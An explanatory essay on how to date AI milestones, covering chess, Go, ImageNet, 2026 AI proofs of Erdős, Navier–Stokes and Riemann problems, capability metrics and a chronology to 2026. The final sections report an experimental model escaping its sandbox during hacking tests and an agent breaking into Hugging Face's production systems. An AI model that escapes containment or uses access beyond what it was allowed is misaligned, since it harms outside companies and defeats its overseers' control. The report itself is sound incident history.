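Chess programs had beaten Kasparov before 1996, but only in fast games, where people make more mistakes. In February 1996 Deep Blue became the first program to win a game against him at normal tournament speed, though it lost the match. It narrowly won the rematch on 11 May 1997, by 3½ points to 2½. If two players are equally strong and draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. The result is therefore strong evidence that Deep Blue was roughly as good as Kasparov, but weak evidence that it was better. IBM then retired the machine, so no further games could settle the question. Two prominent matches between champions and programs in 2002 and 2003 were drawn. Someone who requires reliable superiority would date the milestone to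 about 2006, when Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 without special chips.

The candidate dates for the Go milestone span only nineteen months. AlphaGo won all five of its formal games against Fan Hui but lost two of five informal games played at a faster pace, so even that result depended on the time limits. It beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 and later beat Ke Jie three to none. March 2016 is a reasonable date for when AI beat the best players under match conditions.

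A program that reliably beats normal opponents can still have a hidden weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program of superhuman strength, by using a strategy that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. AlphaGo still belongs on the timeline, but "beat Lee Sedol 4–1" is now easier to defend as a description of its milestone than "mastered Go".

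### Two people and a thousand kinds of object

Human-level image recognition is usually dated to 2015. That date depends almost entirely on how one man did when he labelled photographs himself. The ImageNet challenge asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including over a hundred dog breeds. A program had five guesses per photograph and made an error if none matched the official label.

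Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more, with an error rate of 5.1%. A second volunteer practised on 100 and labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0%. In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94% in a paper titled "Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification". Google reported about 4.8% within a week.

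Karpathy's rate corresponds to about 77 mistakes. Given sampling error alone, his true rate could be anywhere from roughly 4.0% to 6.2%, so Microsoft's lead of 0.16 points is far too small to be meaningful. The choice of human adds more uncertainty. If the second volunteer is the standard, the winning program of 2013, with an error rate just under 12%, had already reached the milestone. In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues tested five trained labellers, using corrected labels that allowed for several right answers per picture. Only the newest models matched the best labeller, who was still ahead of them on everyday objects. The milestone therefore has candidate dates in 2013, 2015 and 2020.

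The challenge also limited teams to two submissions a week, to stop them from tuning their programs to the hidden test images. Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported an error rate of 4.58% in May 2015, but its team had made about 200 submissions in six months, so the organisers barred it for a year.

The 2015 entry is still reasonable, because error rates were falling so fast that they would soon have dropped below any sensible baseline. The Microsoft team cautioned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. The entry should name the test, as in "fell below one trained person's error rate on ImageNet".

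### Open problems, from Robbins to Erdős

Unsolved mathematics problems seem easier to date because there is no human score to argue over. The Robbins conjecture is close to an ideal example. In 1933 Herbert Robbins proposed three equations and asked whether they were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". On 10 October 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof that they were, after a search of about eight days. The proof was short enough for people to check. However, it relied on earlier work by Steve Winker, who had shown that deriving a certain simpler condition would be enough, and EQP derived that condition.

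Thirty years later, the most common mistake was announcing a new solution to a problem that somebody had already solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who later solved Will Brian's hypergraph problem, used GPT-5.2 on Erdős's open questions. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof of problem 333, claiming it was the first that a language model had found entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that problem 397 turned out to be an exercise from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

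The pair had more success on 4 January 2026 with problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier proof. But Erdős's wording was ambiguous, and *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) records the result as the answer to a strengthened version that seems to capture what he meant. A timeline could list this as the first AI solution of an open Erdős problem, but the date would mark the solution of one interpretation of the problem.

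Google DeepMind led the most careful attempt to sort such outcomes. Feng (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, and 23 co-authors ran an AI system on 700 problems that a public database listed as open. They had experts grade 200 candidate solutions. Of these, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but useless, typically because they exploited a loophole in the wording. That left 13 that meant something, in four groups:

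- autonomous resolution, where the system found the first correct solution;
- partial solution, where it was first to answer one part of a problem;
- independent rediscovery, where it found a proof and the team later found an older one;
- literature identification, where it simply located an existing solution.

The first two groups had five problems between them and the last two had eight, though Quanta Magazine gives the split as four and nine. By either count, most of the 13 had already been solved, and the label "open" had often meant only that nobody had searched hard enough for an existing answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since the 13 include both proofs and answers found in the literature, and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were really open. Other collections have the same problem with the label. *OpenFrontiers*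 (2026), a list of open research problems, had to drop one whose answer was already in print.

A rediscovery is still informative if the system worked out the proof itself, because that takes the same ability as proving something new. It is hard to know whether the system did, because a model can reproduce an argument from its enormous training data without citing it, a risk Feng's team called "subconscious plagiarism". Someone compiling a timeline should leave rediscoveries out of the list of new mathematics, and should count one as evidence of ability only if the old proof is different or very unlikely to have been in the training data.

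The first AI proof that mathematicians generally regarded as historically significant came on 20 May 2026. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. OpenAI published comments from nine mathematicians with the proof. One of them, Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended the paper to the field's leading journal "without any hesitation". This proof is a much better candidate for a timeline than problem 728, though it came more than four months later.

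### Who gets the credit

By mid-2026, AI systems had contributed to so many Erdős problems that Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, kept a public tally. *From Solvers to Research* includes an extract with about 60 cases without significant human involvement or any known comparable earlier work. About 60 more had little human involvement, but comparable work was found in the literature. Well over a hundred others were collaborations in which people played a significant part. A timeline compiler who counts only the first group gets about a quarter of the total.

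The most disputed case is the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point at which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a singularity can develop, found by about 10,000 AI agents running at once on an unreleased model.

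People directed the agents that did the proving. OpenAI's researchers launched the effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the prize problems. They gave opposite versions of the question to different groups of agents. When a group of nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents from other problems and gave them the Euler solution to start from. The researchers also passed useful ideas between groups.

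Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the mathematical strategy also came from people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Spain. They had learned to build a singularity by stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions, but the outside force they needed to push the fluid was too rough for the prize problem, so the missing step was to find a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

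The rumour was about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used several companies' models to prove a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They announced their proof about twelve hours before OpenAI announced its result, and OpenAI conceded that they were first on that problem. Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from work the pair had done in its products. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen that work, though it could not rule out that anonymised usage data had helped to train its models. No one outside the company can currently settle whether OpenAI benefited from the pair's work.

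Credit had been disputed before. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) had reported complaints that OpenAI ignored the norms human mathematicians follow. The company answered that it was meeting the usual standards and would make small updates to the paper.

Epoch AI sensibly proposes asking who supplied the conceptual part. By that test, Navier–Stokes was an AI proof built on a human strategy, with people steering the search. The timeline entry can say that. The headlines "AI solves Navier–Stokes" and "mathematicians solve Navier–Stokes with AI" are both defensible, but both leave out something important.

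### What a computer check confirms

Mathematicians used to confirm a proof by reading it. Many of the 2026 proofs came instead with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Proofs without such a check could still contain ordinary mistakes. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, covering the 372 problems mentioned earlier, and withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on that argument. This is a low error rate, but it includes only errors found within a day.

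Readers can miss errors in a proof, and they can also be slow to find them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page human proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, which a Stanford mathematician posted on 20 November. An expert had been reading it for months, but people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

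On the same day, Alpöge released his Riemann proof, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code with no paper. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had recently set out four questions to ask of any such code, and by the next afternoon the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had answered all four. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves that statement and not a subtly altered one. Several proof checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, accepted the proof.

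The last check guarded against a bug in Lean itself that might let a false proof through. Epoch AI had avoided Lean for its open-problems benchmark partly because of this risk. The concern was reasonable, since *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 of bugs that people found in Lean's checkers with the help of AI. Breitner responded with a checker that comes with its own proof that it cannot accept a false result, and the community used it on the Riemann code. This check makes 21 November 2026 an unusually solid confirmation date.

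A Lean check confirms the theorem, though, and does not verify an accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof mixed up the roots. ChatGPT silently corrected them and returned valid Lean code, so anyone who saw only the successful check would have thought the original proof was sound.

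Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not say that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that people still need to read the paper. The Lean check is enough to date the result on a timeline of what AI can prove, but a history of when mathematicians understood the proof needs a later date.

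Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results of 20 November by how "digested" they were. A human-readable proof about the Euler equations came first. A Navier–Stokes proof whose paper needed rewriting came second, and the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which existed only as code, came last.

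That second result also shows why the exact statement of a problem matters. In OpenAI's September proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force drives it. The official prize problem allows such a force, so the proof resolves it as written. In Alpöge and Buckmaster's November result, the fluid breaks down without an outside force, which is probably the version many people had in mind.

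| Date in 2026 | Event | Reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof | First demonstration |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check | First confirmation, by the developer |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes | Outsiders can check it |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster remove the outside force | Stronger version of the problem |
| 20 November | Alpöge releases the Riemann proof | Publication |
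| 21 November | Lean and Mathlib communities certify it | Independent confirmation |

The Clay Institute's convention takes much longer. It requires publication in a recognised outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a timeline based on prizes would include neither result before late 2028.

The Riemann entry also followed a near miss. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased Claude model had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a bound on how many of the relevant points lie where the hypothesis places them. The successful proof came 102 days later. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion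 late in the argument.

### Measuring progress without a finishing line

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) takes up Buckmaster's description of Navier–Stokes as "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison picks out one day in the long improvement of chess programs. Chess had long had a way to record such improvement in the Elo system, which rates players based on their results. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. A program's rating can rise for decades without anyone having to decide when it became good.

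METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, does something similar with the length of tasks. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It works as follows:

1. Collect tasks, mostly in software, that range from seconds to many hours of work.
2. Pay skilled people to do them, and record how long the successful attempts take.
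3. Run the AI system on each task several times.
4. Fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. Read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, so the average over those twenty months was one doubling every 4.2 months. If the old and new tasks are comparable, recent growth has been faster than that average.

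A model with a 27-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, so no one can rely on it for a job of that length. The figure measures the person's working time, not the model's. In METR's 2025 data, the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long, which would be about five hours here if the same proportion holds. The horizon also omits most of the detail about which tasks a model fails, and it describes mainly software work with checkable answers. It depends on who is timed, since a person who knows a codebase well would finish much sooner than a capable stranger. Very long tasks are expensive to time, so the evidence is thinnest for the longest horizons.

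The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into one scale. Developers test different models on different benchmarks, and some benchmarks are far harder than others, so averaging the scores would be unfair. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all known scores at once. The index can compare two models that share no benchmark by using other models that share benchmarks with both, much as Elo ranks chess players who have never played each other.

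The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous best. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate.

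This index covers a much wider range of abilities than METR's measure but is harder to interpret. A task that takes 27 hours is easy to picture, but a score of 174 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, and no point on the scale corresponds to a person's ability. Because the index is a single number, two models with equal scores may also be good at quite different things. When new benchmark results come in, Epoch AI refits its whole statistical model, which can change the scores of older systems. The model and date in a timeline entry for "the first model above 170" could therefore change after the entry was written.

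## The chronology from 1956 to December 2026

The timeline below uses six inclusion rules. An event must have a public date and pass at least one of them.

- Building block: someone showed a technique working, or released a dataset, and other groups later built on it.
- Ability: a machine did something that people in the field had already set as a test, and outsiders could check the result.
- Use: a system reached a million people, or earned or saved at least $20 million a year.
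- Money: a government or an industry started or withdrew support on a scale that changed how much AI work could go on.
- Harm: an AI system seriously harmed outsiders in a way its operators did not intend.
- Law: a binding law written for AI took effect.

It takes years to see what other groups build on, so no event from 2026 can be listed as a building block. Entries under Use are dated from when people could first use the system, even if it passed the threshold later. The Dartmouth workshop passes none of the rules, but far more than 27 events pass at least one. The list favours events that help explain later ones, and another compiler could reasonably replace a third of it.

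| Date | Event | Rule | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Logic Theorist proves theorems | Building block | First runs on a computer |
| July 1958 | Frank Rosenblatt shows the perceptron | Building block | Press demonstration |
| January 1966 | Joseph Weizenbaum describes ELIZA | Building block | Publication |
| November 1966 | US committee finds against machine translation | Money | Publication |
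| July 1968 | Researchers on the Shakey robot describe A* search | Building block | Publication |
| 1973 | Lighthill report criticises AI research in Britain | Money | Publication |
| 1980 | XCON starts checking computer orders | Use | Start of regular use |
| 1982 | Japan begins its Fifth Generation project | Money | Start of the project |
| October 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams train layered networks | Building block | Publication |
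| 1987 | Market for Lisp machines collapses | Money | Approximate year |
| 1989 | Yann LeCun's group reads handwritten postcodes | Building block | Publication |
| 11 May 1997 | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov | Ability | End of the match |
| June 2009 | Fei-Fei Li's group presents ImageNet | Building block | Publication |
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet challenge | Building block | Contest results |
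| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Ability | Match |
| June 2017 | Google researchers describe the transformer | Building block | First public draft |
| 18 March 2018 | Uber test car kills Elaine Herzberg | Harm | Collision |
| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3 | Building block | Publication |
| 30 November 2020 | AlphaFold 2 wins a protein-structure contest | Ability | Contest results |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Use | Public release |
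| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | Building block | Public release |
| 21 January 2025 | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate data centres | Money | Announcement |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Code | Use | Preview release |
| 20 May 2026 | OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | Ability | Publication |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face becomes public | Harm | Disclosure |
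| 2 August 2026 | European Commission can fine makers of general-purpose models | Law | Start of the powers |
| 20 November 2026 | Levent Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | Ability | Publication |

### Search, learning and conversation

The Logic Theorist led directly to the General Problem Solver, which Newell, Shaw and Simon began in 1957. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked an important difference between them and looked for an operation that would reduce it. In principle this method worked on any problem, but somebody had to describe each problem's objects and operations by hand, and the program solved only small puzzles.

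Rosenblatt's perceptron learned from examples. It multiplied each input x by a weight, added up the results, and output 1 if the sum was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. After an error, it changed each weight by (t − y)x, where t is the correct output and y is the actual output. In a 1958 demonstration, an IBM computer simulating the perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty tries.

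If any setting of the weights separates two classes of examples, this procedure will find one, but for many problems no such setting exists. Suppose there are two inputs and the perceptron should answer 1 only when exactly one of them is on. When neither is on, the sum is 0, so the threshold can't be below 0. Each weight alone must exceed the threshold, so the two together also exceed it, and the perceptron wrongly answers 1 when both are on.

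A second layer of artificial neurons solves this problem if there is a way to train the first layer. In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the limits of simple perceptrons and doubted that extra layers would help much. The book discouraged American funders and students. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had already trained networks with several layers in the Soviet Union in 1965, as had Shun'ichi Amari in Japan in 1967, but their work had little influence in the United States at the time.

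ELIZA showed that a program needs very little to keep a conversation going. Weizenbaum, at MIT, gave it a script of keywords, each with patterns to look for and templates for replies. If someone typed "I am unhappy", the program could find "I am", copy whatever came next and ask how long the person had been unhappy. It had no model of unhappiness. Some users confided in it anyway, which disturbed Weizenbaum enough that he became one of the field's best-known critics. Programmers kept writing chatbots with similar scripts for decades.

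From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera. Researchers described the effects of each action in logic so that Shakey could plan its own sequence of actions, such as pushing a ramp up to a platform to reach a block on top. It operated in a few tidy rooms with large, plainly painted objects and was far from able to handle an ordinary office.

The A* method remained in use long after the robot, and programmers still use it, for example to move characters around in video games. To find a short route, A* gives each place n a score f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g is the distance travelled so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. It then explores the place with the lowest score next. As long as h never overestimates, the first complete route that A* selects is a shortest one.

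### The first loss of funding

Machine translation was the first field to lose funding. The US government had spent about $20 million on it by 1966, when an official advisory committee concluded that it was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. US agencies then ended most of their support.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. He saw some value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain. He mainly criticized the work meant to connect the two, especially general-purpose robots. He argued that methods that succeeded on toy problems would fail on real ones because of the combinatorial explosion. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10^20 possible twenty-step plans. After his report, the government ended support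 for AI research at all but two universities.

Lighthill was right about the search methods of the time, since rules of thumb delayed the combinatorial explosion without preventing it. The cuts are harder to defend, because Edinburgh's robot Freddy was about as advanced as any in the world. In the year of his report, it could pick the parts of a wooden toy out of a heap and assemble them. American researchers also had trouble, because a 1969 law limited the military, their main funder, to research with a direct military purpose.

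People often call the years after 1973 the first AI winter because funding fell, but research continued. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student interested in rounding errors, had described an efficient way to calculate how each step of a long computation affects the result. Almost all neural network training now relies on this method. Prolog, a programming language built on logic, appeared in 1972, and MYCIN, the program for diagnosing infections, followed soon afterwards.

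### Expert systems and the second downturn

Researchers won back funding by giving up on general intelligence and building expert systems. They interviewed specialists and wrote the specialists' knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". The first expert system was Dendral, which Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford began in 1965 to identify molecules from laboratory measurements.

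XCON gave companies a commercial reason to build expert systems. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote it for Digital Equipment Corporation, whose customers ordered computers as long lists of parts. Staff often forgot a cable or chose parts that did not fit together. XCON applied its rules one after another until the order was complete, and by the mid-1980s it was saving the company an estimated $25 million to $40 million a year. It eventually had thousands of rules, and Digital needed a permanent team to revise them as products changed.

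Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The goal was to build, over about ten years, computers that could talk with people, translate and reason by running logical deductions on many processors at once. The government spent over ¥50 billion, or about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates. Engineers built working parallel machines, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that the special hardware had little advantage by the time it was ready, and few companies wanted to write programs for it.

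The project had a larger effect on other governments, which funded a good deal of research in response to a forecast of Japanese success that turned out to be wrong. In 1983 Britain, which had cut AI funding after the Lighthill report, announced the £350 million Alvey programme for computing research, and the US military began its Strategic Computing Initiative.

Lisp machines were expensive workstations that ran Lisp, McCarthy's programming language, unusually fast, and many companies bought them to build expert systems. By 1987 general-purpose computers from firms such as Sun could run Lisp well enough at a much lower price, and a market worth about half a billion dollars a year largely disappeared. Expert systems had also disappointed many buyers because they failed abruptly on cases their rules did not cover.

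Useful work again continued during the downturn, which makes it hard to call the period a simple failure. The US military used a scheduling program called DART in the Gulf War of 1991, and it reportedly repaid everything the defence research agency had invested in AI over thirty years. That claim came from people with an interest in the agency's reputation, so it is weaker evidence than a company's accounts would be.

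### How neural networks came back

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams solved the perceptron's training problem for a wide audience in 1986. Their method, backpropagation, has four steps:

1. Give the network an example and let each layer calculate its output in turn.
2. Measure the error E between the final output and the right answer.
3. Work backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how much a small change in each weight w would change E.
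4. Change each weight by −η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Linnainmaa had published the general form of the third step's calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had proposed using it for neural networks. The 1986 paper added a convincing demonstration that the inner layers learn useful features nobody programmed. 1986 therefore has a row in the timeline, although someone who cares mainly about who published first would choose 1970.

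LeCun's group at Bell Labs applied the method to handwritten postcodes in 1989. They used a convolutional network, which passes the same small filter over every part of an image. One filter can therefore detect a vertical stroke anywhere in the image, and the network has far fewer weights to learn. By the end of the 1990s, systems based on this work read more than a tenth of the cheques in the United States. Many researchers nevertheless preferred other statistical methods, which were easier to analyse and often did better on the small datasets they had.

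ImageNet ended the shortage of image data. Li's group paid thousands of people over the internet to label photographs and presented a collection of 3.2 million images in 2009. The annual ImageNet challenge began the next year, using a subset of about 1.2 million training images. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a network with 60 million adjustable numbers. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

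AlexNet's overall design was similar to that of LeCun's 1989 network. The main changes were scale and speed. The team trained the network for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. They also used simpler artificial neurons, which learn faster, and switched off a random half of the neurons in some layers during training to stop the network from memorising its examples. Within a few years nearly every entrant in the challenge used deep networks, and companies were competing to hire people who could build them. AlphaGo then combined such networks with search, so both 1950s approaches contributed to its 2016 victory.

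Short timelines tend to jump from the second downturn to AlexNet, leaving out the cheque readers and the publication of ImageNet. Yet neural networks had been in commercial use for more than fifteen years by the time of AlexNet.

Timelines also often omit the death of Elaine Herzberg. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and discarded its record of her path each time. Uber had switched off the car's own emergency braking to avoid erratic stops, and investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a video on a phone. Uber stopped public-road testing for months and sold the division in 2020. Her death shows that a program can recognise most objects in a contest and still be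 unsafe in traffic, which a list of successes hides.

### Language models reach the public

Before 2017, most language systems read a sentence one word at a time and carried a summary forward, which made training slow and tended to lose information from early words. The transformer instead compares all the words with one another directly. It turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, and combines them as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The product QKᵀ compares every word's query with every word's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the results from growing too large, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1 for each word. Each word's new representation is the weighted average of all the values.

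A transformer compares the words in a text with one another, so in the sentence "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", its representation of "it" can draw heavily on "trophy". Processors can make all these comparisons at once during training, which suits graphics chips very well. However, a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT both used the transformer design in 2018.

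GPT-3 was largely the same idea at a much greater size. It had 175 billion adjustable numbers, about ten times as many as the largest published language model of a few months earlier. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text, yet it could translate or answer questions after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. In January 2020 a team at the company had found that prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computation C, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), so ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11%. The improvement was small for so much added computation, but it was predictable, which gave companies a reason to pay for larger models.

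AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, passed a test that biologists had been running since 1994. Every two years the organisers give entrants the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Entrants predict the shapes and are scored from 0 to 100. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and predictions that score around 90 are roughly as accurate as laboratory methods. DeepMind later released predictions for over 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 2 is less reliable for proteins that have no fixed shape, and predicting a shape is only one part of finding a drug.

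Few of ChatGPT's techniques were new in November 2022. OpenAI further trained a successor of GPT-3 on conversations that people had written. People then ranked several of its answers to the same prompt, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI trained the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scored highly. ChatGPT was free and easy to talk to. It had an estimated 100 million users within about two months, and Google rushed to release a competitor, Bard, in March 2023. ChatGPT also stated falsehoods confidently, a fault that later models reduced but did not eliminate.

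### Reasoning models and agents

OpenAI's o1 models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers had known since 2022 that asking a model to work step by step improves its answers. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to make the model better at choosing steps, finding mistakes and trying another approach. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and the full o1 model solved 74%. Accuracy rose with the amount of training and with how long the model worked on each question.

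OpenAI kept most of the method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and published a detailed description of how it trained the model. DeepSeek showed that rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming was enough to produce long chains of reasoning. By that summer, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

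An agent is a model that works in a loop. It proposes an action, such as running a program or editing a file, and ordinary software carries the action out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. Claude Code did this inside a programmer's own files. Anthropic made it generally available in May 2025, and about six months later it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. It easily passes the Use rule, though it was not the first coding agent.

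An agent's performance depends heavily on the software around its model. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean developer community's summary of an annual report by the investor Nathan Benaich, gives results for GLM-5.1, a Chinese model. Its score on 100 programming tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5% when testers changed its tools, feedback and the information it received, without retraining it. Dating an agent's ability by the model's release could therefore place it months too early.

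Stargate belongs in the timeline for the same reason as the Fifth Generation project. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle said they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, more than a thousand times what Japan spent in the 1980s, before adjusting for inflation. The row records the announced plan because nobody can yet say how much of the money will go to those data centres.

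### The four entries for 2026

The unit-distance result, the first of the year's major proofs, meets the Ability rule because Erdős had posed the problem and outside mathematicians checked the answer. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September also meets the rule, but the chronology omits it because a third mathematics row for the same year would add little and take space from other subjects.

The Riemann hypothesis has a particularly strong claim to be a milestone because David Hilbert put it on his list of problems for the twentieth century in 1900. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day. They ran their checkers on an inert copy so that any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. It found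 no errors, and he published his scripts so that anyone can repeat it.

The proof has so far been harder to explain than to check. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that it probably has more lines of Lean than people had ever written by hand. A number theorist whom Torres cites thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Rubinstein also began a guide for human readers, with help from three companies' AI systems, and it grew from 164 to 265 pages in a day. The guide reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality and that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright.

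The year's setback is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was internally testing an experimental model's hacking skills when, according to PyTorchKR's summary, an agent breached Hugging Face's production systems. The model had first escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The test's purpose partly explains the breach, since the agent was probably doing roughly what the evaluators wanted, but in a place they had not intended. The event still passes the Harm rule because the attack hit an outside company's working systems. More cases became public that summer, including one that Anthropic disclosed about its own testing, but the table lists only the first.

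The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 but took effect in stages. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties such as documenting their training since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This chronology uses the later date because it counts a law as a milestone once somebody can enforce it. In June, Anthropic suspended its new model, Claude Fable 5, days after releasing it, when US authorities raised security concerns. That event doesn't qualify under the same rule because no law written for AI took effect.

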